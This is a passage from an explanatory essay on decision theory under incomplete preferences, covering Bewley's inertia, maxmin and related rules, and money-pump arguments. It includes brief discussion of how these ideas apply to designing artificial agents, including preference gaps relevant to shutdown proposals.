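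Inertia can also block trades that look sensible. In Dana and Riedel's example, two agents hold exactly opposite positions, so pooling would cancel all their exposure. Each position is the sum of two random walks, each with a variance of 1 per period. The agents know that the first walk has no drift, but the second may drift by anything from −κ to κ per period. Each agent would give up half a unit of average payoff to remove one unit of variance. Under its most optimistic prior, an agent therefore values its position at κ per period, minus 1 for the two units of variance. If κ is greater than 1, the agent prefers its position to full insurance under this prior, so inertia rules out full insurance. In one equilibrium, the agents insure the first walk completely and leave the second uninsured, whereas agents using maxmin expected utility would insure both.

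Dana and Riedel compare this with a regulation that lets a bank make a trade only if it improves the bank's outcome under every stress test, and they warn that such a rule might easily dry up markets. The damage depends on how large the uncertainty is. In *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, Rigotti and Shannon (2005) give conditions under which uncertainty stops some assets from being traded, but they also prove that a small amount of uncertainty moves equilibria only slightly from those of the standard theory.

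An agent can choose in other ways when its preferences do not rank the options. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) presents a theory in which this happens when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Hill derives two strategies for choosing in such cases, one of which uses only the beliefs in which the agent is confident enough.

### Three definitions of the status quo

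A textbook agent chooses a plan for its whole life at the start, with an action for every contingency, so it is not obvious what its status quo would be. Bewley gives three definitions of the term.

In the simplest case, a new option is one the agent had thought impossible, and the status quo is what it had planned to do before the surprise. The agent begins with an undominated plan, meaning one that no available plan beats under every prior. After a surprise, it switches to a new plan only if that plan is better than the old one under every prior. This rule makes sense only if the agent can still carry out the old plan. The false assumption that led to the surprise is irrational only if the agent had good reason to doubt it.

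Bewley's second definition allows the agent to foresee the new options. A new batch of actions arrives in each period, and one of them is to ignore the batch, which always yields zero. A plan has the inertia property if it uses a batch only where doing so is better, under every prior, than ignoring that batch and keeping the rest of the plan the same.

Some problems have no undominated plan with this property. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent knows it will be offered a $100 ticket on rain for $45, then a $100 ticket on no rain for $45. Each ticket has an expected gain between −$5 and $15, so under the inertia rule, the agent will refuse the second ticket whether or not it bought the first. Because it foresees this, it must also refuse the first. But buying both tickets costs $90 and pays $100 for certain, so refusing both is a dominated plan.

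Bewley excludes such cases by assuming independence between batches. What the agent does with one batch must not affect the rewards from another, and the prior set must allow beliefs about the separate batches to be combined as independent. (He also needs a technical condition that lets the rewards distinguish the final states.) His Theorem 3 says that an undominated plan with the inertia property then exists. The argument goes roughly as follows:

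1. Treat each batch as a separate problem. If ignoring it is undominated, ignore it. Otherwise choose an undominated way of using it that is better than ignoring it under every prior.
2. Each of these choices maximises expected reward under at least one prior for its own batch, because it is undominated.
3. By independence, the prior set contains a distribution that combines these separate priors.
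4. The whole plan maximises expected reward under the combined distribution, so no other plan can be better under every prior.

The theorem shows that inertia is compatible with full foresight, but it applies only to unrelated choices. The two rain tickets don't meet this condition because they depend on the same event.

Bewley's third definition does not require a complete plan. Nobody can list every contingency in advance, and Bewley says powerful computers would not help, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". The agent works with approximate models and keeps revising them. When it becomes aware of an option it has not planned for, it takes the option only if doing so looks like an improvement at that moment. This definition fits ordinary life best but is the hardest to defend, as Bewley shows with an example.

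### The insurance that might be offered

A person gets utility log(1 + x) from spending x in each of periods 0 and 2. Income arrives only in period 2 and is either 3 or 5. The probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. In period 0 the person can borrow without interest and repay in period 2. In period 1 there is a small chance α that somebody will offer insurance, which adds two units of spending if income is low for each unit given up if it is high.

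If the person ignores this possibility and plans for a low-income probability of 1/3, the best plan is to borrow and spend 2 now, which leaves 1 in the low state and 3 in the high state. This plan is undominated when insurance is not considered.

If the insurance does turn up, the person refuses it under the inertia assumption, because buying it raises expected utility under some priors and lowers it under others. Adding a small amount a in the low state costs a/2 in the high state, and the marginal utilities are 1/2 in the low state and 1/4 in the high state. If the low state has probability 1/6, the purchase is worth at most a/12 − 5a/48 = −a/48, a loss. If the probability is 1/3, a small purchase is worth about a/12, a gain.

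Now compare a plan that takes the possible offer into account. The person borrows a little more, ε, and buys ε of insurance if the offer comes. The insurance then covers the extra repayment in the low state. For each unit of ε, with ε small, the change in expected utility is:

| Probability of low income | If the offer comes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | +1/48 | +1/24 |
| 1/3 | +1/12 | 0 |

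The overall gain is a weighted average of the two columns, with weight α on the offer. It is positive across the whole range, including both ends, however small α is. The careless plan is therefore worse than an available alternative under every prior, even though refusing the insurance in period 1 looked harmless.

The original plan was fragile because only the most pessimistic prior supported it. If the person had planned for a probability below 1/3, ignoring a sufficiently unlikely offer would have been fine. Bewley considers restricting agents to plans that suit some prior in the interior of the set, but this would conflict with inertia because sometimes the only undominated plans that improve on the status quo are optimal for priors near the edge. He instead argues that a sensible person with limited foresight might well show inertia, since it avoids frequent changes of plan.

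### Unsettled beliefs and unsettled tastes

Bewley's agent has one utility function but many priors, while the agents in the multi-utility theorem know the probabilities but have many utility functions. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls these two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". The paper characterises the model with one prior and many utilities, then shows that, under independence and continuity, a partial completeness property jointly characterises the two models.

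An agent may also be undecided about both probabilities and utilities. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, axiomatise a model in which the agent prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under every combination of a prior from one set and a utility function from another. Bewley's model is the special case with one utility function. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) finds that separating beliefs from tastes when both are unsettled requires a stronger version of the usual assumption that the agent values a prize equally in every state.

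*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) measures unsettled beliefs and unsettled tastes separately. It measures an agent's unsettled beliefs about rain by comparing a bet on rain with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. If the agent's priors range from 0.3 to 0.5, it cannot rank the bet against lotteries with winning chances from 30% to 50%, so the measure is the width of that range, 0.2. In the paper's general model, this number does not depend on the prizes or on the agent's attitude to risk. Unsettled tastes are measured by the range of sure amounts that the agent cannot rank against a lottery with known odds. In a simple portfolio problem, greater incompleteness makes the agent's holdings less predictable and slower to respond to price changes.

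### What would an artificial agent's status quo be?

Economists developed inertia with people and firms in mind, so applying it to an artificial agent means extrapolating. Doing nothing, the obvious candidate for the status quo, would work only for offers that the agent can decline without disturbing anything else. Bewley assumes that the null action yields zero in every state, but stopping rarely does when a system is driving a lorry or halfway through moving a database.

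Treating the agent's current plan as the status quo is closer to Bewley's surprise version. But many trained systems produce one action at a time and store no plan to compare a new option against. A designer could have the system write down a plan, but would then have to decide how to treat new instructions. If an instruction counts as a new option, an inert agent carries on as before unless obeying is better under every prior. The designer probably wants the opposite, so the status quo would have to include following new instructions.

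A third possibility is behaviour the operators have already approved, such as what the previous version of the system would have done. The agent would then depart from it only when an alternative had higher expected utility under every prior. With a large prior set this might rarely happen, so whoever chose the approved behaviour would in effect make most of the agent's decisions.

It is also unclear what would count as a surprise for a trained system. A system that gives almost everything some small probability is never surprised in Bewley's strict sense. The foreseen version requires the options to be independent, which seems unlikely for an agent working on one long task. That leaves the incomplete-planning version, which the insurance example undermines.

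Bewley could not see how an experimenter would manipulate people's starting positions, because the subjects would expect a series of offers. With an artificial agent, however, the experimenter can restart the system many times, with A as the status quo in half the runs and B in the other half. An agent with a gap and inertia would keep whichever option it started with, even after a slight improvement to the other. An agent that attached a fixed penalty to switching might do the same, so the experimenter should also start some runs at A-minus and offer A. The agent with the gap would switch for any improvement, while the agent with the penalty would stay at A-minus if the improvement were smaller than the penalty.

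## What do different rules choose when there are many priors?

Bewley's rule often leaves an agent with several acceptable plans, and the agent then keeps its current one by inertia. Some other rules use the same set of priors to give every act a score, while others use it only to narrow down the options. One small example is enough to show how most of these rules differ.

There are two states, and the agent knows only that the probability p of the first is between 0.1 and 0.9. Payoffs are in units of utility.

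| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | Range over the prior set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2p | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2p | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A and B are gambles on opposite states, and C is a safe act.

### Six rules, three acts

Maxmin expected utility and inertia are already familiar, and so is maximality, which excludes an act only if another is better under every prior. The other rules are these:

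- α-maxmin scores each act by α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's pessimism, and α = 1 gives maxmin.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an act falls short of the best available act under each prior. It picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- E-admissibility permits an act if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior.

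| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Lowest values: A 1.2, B 1.2, C 1.5 | C |
| α-maxmin | A and B score 2.8 − 1.6α, C scores 1.5 | C if α is above 0.8125, A or B if it is below |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfalls: A 1.6, B 1.6, C 1.3 | C |
| Maximality | No act beats another under every prior | A, B or C |
| E-admissibility | A is best if p ≥ 0.5, B if p ≤ 0.5 | A or B |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | No act beats another under every prior | Whichever act the agent holds |

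Maxmin picks C, although C is not the best act under any prior. Maximality also permits C, because neither A nor B beats it under every prior. A beats C only if p is above 0.25, and B beats C only if p is below 0.75.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, use an example with the same structure to distinguish maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility. They stress that E-admissibility does not work by comparing acts in pairs. If only A and C are available, C is E-admissible because it is better than A when p is below 0.25. Once B is added, C is no longer E-admissible, although neither A nor B beats C under every prior.

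Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that once we remove any act that another matches or beats in every state, every E-admissible act is maximal, and so is every act that maxmin picks. He also considers interval dominance, a still more permissive rule that excludes an act only if its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest. This rule takes little computation but permits too many acts. In his example of six bets on a coin, it keeps one bet that another beats under every prior.

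Minimax regret also depends on the menu, and more awkwardly, because adding an act that the agent doesn't take can change its choice between two others. With only A and C available, A falls short of C by at most 0.3 (at p = 0.1) and C falls short of A by up to 1.3 (at p = 0.9), so the rule picks A. When B is added, the rule picks C.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all avoid the simplest kind of exploitation, in which an agent accepts several bets that together lose in every state. If the agent would definitely accept each bet rather than not bet at all, then each has a positive expected value under every prior. Their sum does too, so the bets together cannot lose in every state. Exploitation is harder to avoid when offers arrive one after another.

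### The axioms behind maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maxmin its axioms in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, which says that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Two further axioms replace full independence:

- Certainty independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h, for any h that gives the same lottery in every state.
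- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The example shows why the maxmin rule must drop full independence. The maxmin agent is indifferent between A and B. Suppose we mix each with A in equal parts. A mixed with itself is still A, with a worst case of 1.2. But B mixed with A yields 2 in both states, because each act does well where the other does badly. The agent therefore prefers the second mixture, although independence would require indifference. Mixing with a sure payoff cannot have this effect, since it changes both acts' scores in the same way.

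The theorem says that these axioms hold exactly when there are a utility function and a closed, convex prior set such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. The prior set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Certainty independence includes ordinary independence for lotteries with known odds, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies a utility function.
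2. Monotonicity and continuity give every act a value, namely the sure utility that the agent finds equally good.
3. By certainty independence, adding a constant to an act's payoffs adds the same constant to its value, and multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
4. By uncertainty aversion, the value of an equal mixture of two acts is at least the average of their values. The value is therefore a concave function of the payoffs.
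5. A concave function with these properties is the lowest of a collection of linear ones. Monotonicity makes each linear function an expectation under some probability distribution, and those distributions form the prior set.

α-maxmin does not always satisfy uncertainty aversion. If α is 0.25, A and B both score 2.4, but an equal mixture of them scores only 2. Such an agent likes the uncertainty and would refuse to hedge.

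### Why does a coin toss beat the safe act?

Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This gives 3 or 1 with equal chances in state 1, and 1 or 3 with equal chances in state 2, so its expected value is 2 whatever p is, while C is worth 1.5. A biased coin also has an expected value above 1.5 in both states if its chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4.

Once the coin toss is an option, maxmin and minimax regret both choose it, and maximality no longer permits C. E-admissibility had already excluded C. Troffaes shows that, in general, no randomised choice among the other acts can beat an E-admissible act under every prior, because the E-admissible act is best under some prior, and under that prior it is at least as good as any weighted average of the others. He counts this in favour of E-admissibility. Maximality can permit an act that a coin toss would beat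 if the coin toss is not listed as an option.

Schervish and colleagues restate and extend Peter Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility agree if the agent can mix its options freely and the prior set is closed. They also construct a three-state case in which the two rules differ even with mixing, because the prior set lacks part of its boundary. A missing boundary can also make maxmin overlook a better option. If p could be anything above 0.25 but not 0.25 itself, A would beat C under every prior, yet maxmin would treat them as equal because the lower limit of A's expected utility would be 1.5, the same as C's. A designer can avoid both problems by including the boundary points in the prior set.

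Whether randomising helps depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. Troffaes describes maxmin as the best reply in a game where nature picks the distribution to hurt the agent. If nature had to pick before the coin toss, the coin would guarantee 2. If nature could pick after seeing how the coin landed, the agent would get 1.2 either way, and C would be better.

The agent must also stick to the coin's result. If the coin lands heads, a maxmin agent holds A, which it values at 1.2, and would swap it for C. These reversals become more serious when the agent learns about the state itself.

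### Completing Bewley's preferences

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, treat Bewley's rule and maxmin as two stages of one decision rather than as rivals. They give the agent two preference relations. The first contains "objectively rational" preferences, which the agent could convince others are right, and the second contains "subjectively rational" preferences, which others could not convince the agent are wrong. The first relation can be incomplete, but the second must be complete because the agent has to choose.

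Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) compare this with the law in the longer working-paper version. A criminal court convicts only if it can defend the verdict to any reasonable person, whereas a civil court has to find for one side even when the evidence would leave reasonable people divided.

The first relation satisfies full independence and ranks every pair of acts that have no uncertainty about the state. The second satisfies completeness and certainty independence. Both are transitive, monotone and continuous. Two axioms then connect them:

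- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively at least as good too.
- Caution: if g is not objectively at least as good as a sure option f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

The theorem is that all these conditions hold exactly when one utility function and one prior set represent both relations, the first by Bewley's rule and the second by maxmin. We can see why by working out what A is worth to the agent:

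1. A sure payoff of 1.2 or less is no better than A under any prior, so A is objectively at least as good. By consistency, it is subjectively at least as good.
2. If the sure payoff is above 1.2, then A is worse under some prior. By caution, the sure payoff is subjectively at least as good as A.
3. By continuity, A must be exactly as good as a sure 1.2, its lowest expected utility.

The same steps work for any act, so the agent can rank two uncertain acts by comparing their sure equivalents. The theorem does not need uncertainty aversion as a separate axiom because caution already implies it. Gilboa and colleagues can also drop certainty independence from the second relation if they strengthen caution slightly, so that the agent strictly prefers the sure option.

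Consistency seems hard to reject, since an agent that violated it would be choosing against its own best arguments. Caution is much more demanding. Without it, the agent can still use maxmin for its final choices, but perhaps with a smaller prior set than the one behind its objective preferences. If the preferences behind its final choices satisfy full independence, that smaller set contains a single distribution, and the agent maximises expected utility. Maxmin is therefore one of several ways to complete Bewley's preferences, and choosing a single prior is another.

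### One supporting prior, or all of them?

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* studies Bewley's rule alongside the "justifiable preferences" that Lehrer and Teper introduced in 2011, which need the support of only one prior rather than all of them. An agent with justifiable preferences is indifferent among A, B and C. It is also indifferent between A and a sure 1.6, although it prefers a sure 1.6 to C. Whenever this agent is indifferent between two options in this odd way, Bewley's agent cannot compare them.

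The paper's general model combines the two rules and may violate both completeness and transitivity. Suppose an agent has two advisers. The first puts p between 0.1 and 0.4, which makes A worth 1.2 to 1.8. The second puts p between 0.6 and 0.9, which makes A worth 2.2 to 2.8. The agent counts one option as at least as good as another if at least one adviser ranks them that way under all of that adviser's priors. The first adviser would take a sure 1.8 over A, and the second would take A over a sure 2.2. The agent accepts both recommendations, so it would trade 2.2 for A and then A for 1.8, even though it prefers 2.2 to 1.8.

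A second test reverses the roles: every adviser must find at least one prior that supports the ranking. The paper's theorems say how the axioms constrain the use of the two tests:

- Completeness means that passing either test is enough. The agent is then indifferent between A and any sure payoff from 1.8 to 2.2.
- A weak form of transitivity, which rules out the slide from 2.2 to 1.8, means that a ranking must pass both tests. The agent then has a gap between A and any sure payoff strictly between 1.8 and 2.2.
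- With both axioms, the agent averages the margins from the two tests, which makes A worth exactly 2.

When an agent uses several models of the world that rank two options differently, it may have a preference gap between the options or be indifferent between them, depending on how it combines the rankings. The same two models can produce either result.

Another extension lets some priors count for more than others, instead of treating each one as either in or out of the set. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses such a model, which Faro proposed in 2015. The drawback is that these preferences are transitive only if they reduce to Bewley's original model.

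### Which rules leave preferential gaps?

Maxmin ranks every pair of acts, as in the Ellsberg urn example, and so does α-maxmin. Neither rule can therefore produce the preference gaps that some shutdown proposals need.

Bewley's relation leaves gaps in the ranking of A, B and C, and maximality lets the agent choose freely between the unranked options. But these gaps come only from the agent's beliefs, so they may not be where they are needed. If the agent were certain that one option led to an early shutdown and another to a late one, a single utility function would rank them, however many priors the agent had. Leaving outcomes themselves unranked requires several utility functions, as in the multi-utility representation.

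The 2010 theorem also suggests a risk in giving an agent incomplete preferences and then training it to be decisive. Suppose developers reward the agent for always reaching a decision, for following its Bewley preferences when they rank the options, and for taking the safe option when they don't. If its choices also stay transitive and continuous, these are roughly the conditions that turn Bewley's preferences into maxmin. The agent's reasoning might still distinguish a well-supported ranking from an arbitrary one, but its choices would come from a complete ranking.

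A tester could recover some of the distinction from those choices. Gilboa and colleagues cite an earlier result that f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when the agent still chooses f over g after both are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. The maxmin agent chooses C over A. But when each is mixed equally with B, A's mixture is worth 2 for sure and C's is worth only 1.35 in the worst case, so the agent switches. The switch shows that A is better than C under at least one prior. This would be a practical test if the agent's choices were stable enough and the tester could offer it real mixtures.

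### Is maxmin too cautious?

Critics have often called it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case. In an example from the working paper, one act pays 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount, and the alternative pays 0 for certain. If the agent has no information, its prior set contains every distribution, including one that makes the bad state certain, so an agent using maxmin refuses the bet. With a million states, for example, it gives up a gain of 1 in 999,999 of them to avoid a loss of 0.01 in the other.

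Gilboa and colleagues agree that caution is an extreme axiom if the prior set contains every distribution compatible with hard evidence. But they reply that the set in the 1989 theorem comes from the agent's preferences and need not be that large. In the example, a very mild restriction removes the most embarrassing result. If the set excludes distributions that give the bad state a probability above 99%, the worst remaining case has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.0099, just above zero, so the agent accepts the bet.

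*The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) shows how caution depends on the set for a broader class of agents, which value each act at the lowest certainty equivalent that any preference in some set would give it. Such an agent is the least uncertainty-averse one that is still at least as averse as every preference in the set, and enlarging the set in an appropriate sense makes it more averse. On this view, a maxmin agent with one prior simply maximises expected utility, and it becomes more cautious as its set of priors grows.

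The reply is right, I think many designers would say, but it leaves them with the harder job of choosing the set.

In the three-act example, maxmin picks C if p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but A or B if the range is 0.3 to 0.7. The choice changes when the range becomes narrower than 0.25 to 0.75. Evidence will seldom settle whether the lower limit should be 0.2 or 0.3, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like the significance level in a statistical test.

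As Troffaes notes, narrowing the set of priors can only remove acts from those that maximality and E-admissibility permit. Maxmin can instead choose an act it had previously rejected, as it does here when its choice changes from C to A or B.

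## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited by a series of offers?

The traveller who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari is in no trouble when there is only one choice to make, since neither holiday is a mistake. Trouble can start when choices come one after another. Let A be the scuba holiday with $50 of spending money, A-minus the same holiday without the money, and B the safari. The traveller holds A, and a travel agency makes two offers:

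1. Swap A for B. The traveller prefers neither, so maximality permits the swap.
2. Swap B for A-minus. The traveller prefers neither of these either, so maximality again permits the swap.

A traveller who accepts both offers ends up with A-minus, and the agency is $50 richer. Yet the traveller prefers A to A-minus and could have kept A by refusing the first offer. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something it likes less than what it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this example in 1997.

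### Permitted to lose or forced to lose?

*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a different kind of victim. A job candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays a lot more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings prestige for only slightly less money. A dean who charges $20 per swap can lead the candidate round the circle and back to the first contract, $60 poorer. The candidate prefers every swap to refusing it. (A candidate who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first, but Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help.)

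The traveller's preferences don't require either swap. If the traveller accepts the first and refuses the second, the agency has merely exchanged a safari for a scuba holiday and $50, which it may not have wanted. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits the agent to do so but doesn't require it at every step.

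The argument for completeness works only with a forcing money pump, in which the agent's preferences require it to make the choices that lead to a loss. If its preferences only permit those choices, the agent can avoid the loss by choosing differently where it has no preference, without changing its preferences. Gustafsson accepts that a non-forcing pump is an implausible way to exploit anyone, so he constructs a forcing one.

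### How caution becomes a trap

Gustafsson first argues that the traveller should refuse the first swap:

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with A-minus when A was available for free. If the traveller's preferences and beliefs are rational, at least one of the two choices must therefore be irrational.
2. The second choice is not irrational. A is no longer available by then, so having given it up is a sunk cost, and the traveller doesn't prefer B to A-minus.
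3. The first choice is therefore irrational if the traveller goes on to accept A-minus.
4. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later. So the first swap is irrational even if the traveller would go on to keep B.

Step 2 relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options it can still reach.

An agent that follows this advice keeps A and escapes Chang's money pump. But the same caution exposes it to another. Let A-double-minus be slightly worse than A-minus, and B-minus slightly worse than B, and suppose that none of these small differences closes the gap between the two kinds of holiday. The agent holds A and knows that four offers may follow:

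| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A-minus and the offers stop | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | It gets A-double-minus and the offers stop | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | It gets B and the offers stop | Offer 4 follows |
| 4 | It gets B-minus | It keeps A |

The agent uses backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account earlier:

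- At offer 4, it has a gap between B-minus and A, so it might take either.
- At offer 3, refusing might lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. Caution makes it accept B.
- At offer 2, it therefore faces A-double-minus or B, and might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing might lead to A-double-minus, which is worse than A-minus, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A-minus. Caution makes it accept A-minus.

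The agent ends up with A-minus, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson can also chain many rounds of this pump so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid the rest.

The argument relies on the premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. This makes sense for a theory of rationality, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. An engineer would also want to know how often anyone makes such a series of offers.

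Separability is the more important assumption. Suppose the traveller always breaks ties in favour of B and knows it. The first swap then seems harmless, but Gustafsson still considers it irrational, because he thinks the traveller is not obliged to follow the habit at the second offer. If the agent's earlier choices could rule out B-minus at offer 4, the series of offers would not exploit the agent.

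### Do any theorems settle the matter?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists, and goes through the usual candidates:

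- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive utilities from axioms about preferences and don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. Cox's theorem also concerns only beliefs.
- The complete class theorem says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

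Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which he says overlooks completeness altogether.

The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they need substantive assumptions. Thornley also points out that philosophers use them to argue that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the AI safety argument depends on the claim that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy the axioms. He answers both versions with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the traveller who gave up A for B refuses A-minus and keeps B.

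The policy would be a poor one if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent may take A or move on to a choice between X and Y:

1. An agent with foresight moves on only if at least one of X and Y is not worse than A.
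2. Suppose the policy then conflicts with a preference. It rules out X because X is worse than A, and so requires Y, although the agent prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Both options are then worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The policy also prevents exploitation through Gustafsson's four offers. At offer 4, the agent has already turned down B, so it won't take B-minus and keeps A instead. At offer 3, refusing now leads to A, so caution no longer gives the agent a reason to choose B, and it may accept or refuse. At offer 2, it won't take A-double-minus because it has already turned down A-minus. At offer 1, accepting gives A-minus, while refusing gives either A or B. A cautious agent now refuses, because A is better than A-minus and B is not worse.

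Gustafsson would object that the policy violates separability. But the agent can avoid the loss without complete preferences, so the money pump gives little reason to expect capable systems to have them. This also affects Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, which, as Thornley notes, assume completeness.

### Three responses to the same two offers

An agent can escape Chang's money pump in several ways. The table shows what each one permits when the agent knows that both offers are coming.

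| Way of choosing | A or B? | B or A-minus? | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one swap at a time | Either | Either | A, B or A-minus |
| Inertia | Keeps A | Keeps B, if it somehow has B | A |
| Choosing a whole plan and keeping to it | As planned | As planned | A or B |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Either | Keeps B | A or B |

Inertia is the simplest response. It blocks the first swap, because the agent doesn't prefer B to A. The agent doesn't need to remember past choices or forecast later offers, but it may miss out on gains. Suppose the second offer is A-plus, the scuba holiday plus $100, instead of A-minus. The agent prefers A-plus to A, but can get A-plus only by accepting B first. If it applies inertia to each swap separately, it refuses B and keeps A.

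The agent can avoid this by applying inertia to whole plans, since it prefers the plan that ends in A-plus to the plan of keeping A. It must then treat the plan that ends in A-plus as its status quo even while it holds B, because it doesn't prefer A-plus to B. People easily misunderstand each other on this subject. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one commenter takes a lack of preference to mean "don't trade either for the other", but the rule he is criticising allows the agent to pick either.

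The second response is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it. The available plans lead to A, B or A-minus, and the agent never adopts the one that leads to A-minus because it prefers A. Philosophers call an agent resolute if it carries out its original plan even when it would later prefer to do something else. In this case the agent can keep to its plan without acting against its preferences, because if it planned to keep B, it doesn't prefer A-minus to B when the second offer comes.

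Planning also solves a puzzle of Brian Hedden's that caution cannot. In the version that Seamus Bradley discusses, one box contains the safari tickets and another the scuba tickets. On Monday the traveller must put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday the traveller chooses a box. Taking the box without the money wastes $50, yet the traveller has no preference between the boxes even when one contains the money. Refusing a risky first step doesn't help, because the same waste is possible whichever box gets the money. The traveller can avoid the waste by planning on Monday to take the box with the money and then doing so.

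### Strong maximality

Dynamic Strong Maximality, the third response, adds a memory to a rule for single choices. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed the original rule for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. In his example, a teacher has only interval scores for three pupils:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
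|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

When two students' scores in a subject overlap, the teacher doesn't judge either one better at it. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann's and Carol's scores overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them against each other.

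If one of the three is to get a prize, maximality permits Ann or Carol, since the teacher ranks nobody above Carol. But Carol ranks equally with Bob, and Bob is out because of Ann. Strong maximality therefore excludes Carol too. Formally, it permits an option x from a menu M exactly when there are no y and z in M such that

- a chain of indifferences within M connects x to z (x may itself be z), and
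- the agent prefers y to z.

Richard Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, this rule always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. This means that if the agent considers each option in a series at least as good as the next, it doesn't prefer the last to the first. This condition is weaker than transitivity. If the preferences are transitive, strong maximality and ordinary maximality permit the same options.

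### Petersen's rule

On its own, strong maximality does not stop the traveller from taking A-minus at the second offer, when only B and A-minus remain. Sami Petersen proposed Dynamic Strong Maximality in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) to deal with this. Write S(n) for the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those available at point n, and let n₀ be the starting point. If the agent knows what every plan leads to, the rule amounts to this: it may follow plan p at point n exactly when

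- p is in S(n), and
- no plan q in S(n) was in S(n₀) when p was not.

The first condition depends on the plans that are still available. The second breaks some of the ties according to which plans were acceptable at the start. At the second offer, B and A-minus both satisfy the first condition, but only B was acceptable at the start, because A was better than A-minus. The agent therefore keeps B. For the same reason, it takes the box with the money in Hedden's puzzle.

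Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, and this is the stronger property. His results assume Suzumura-consistent preferences:

| How the agent looks ahead | Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each offer as the last | Strong maximality | Certainty | Unexploitable |
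| Makes a new plan at each point | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty, or uncertainty with independent probabilities | Opportunistic |
| Uses backward induction | Strong maximality | Certainty | May fail to be opportunistic |
| Uses backward induction | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty or uncertainty | Opportunistic |

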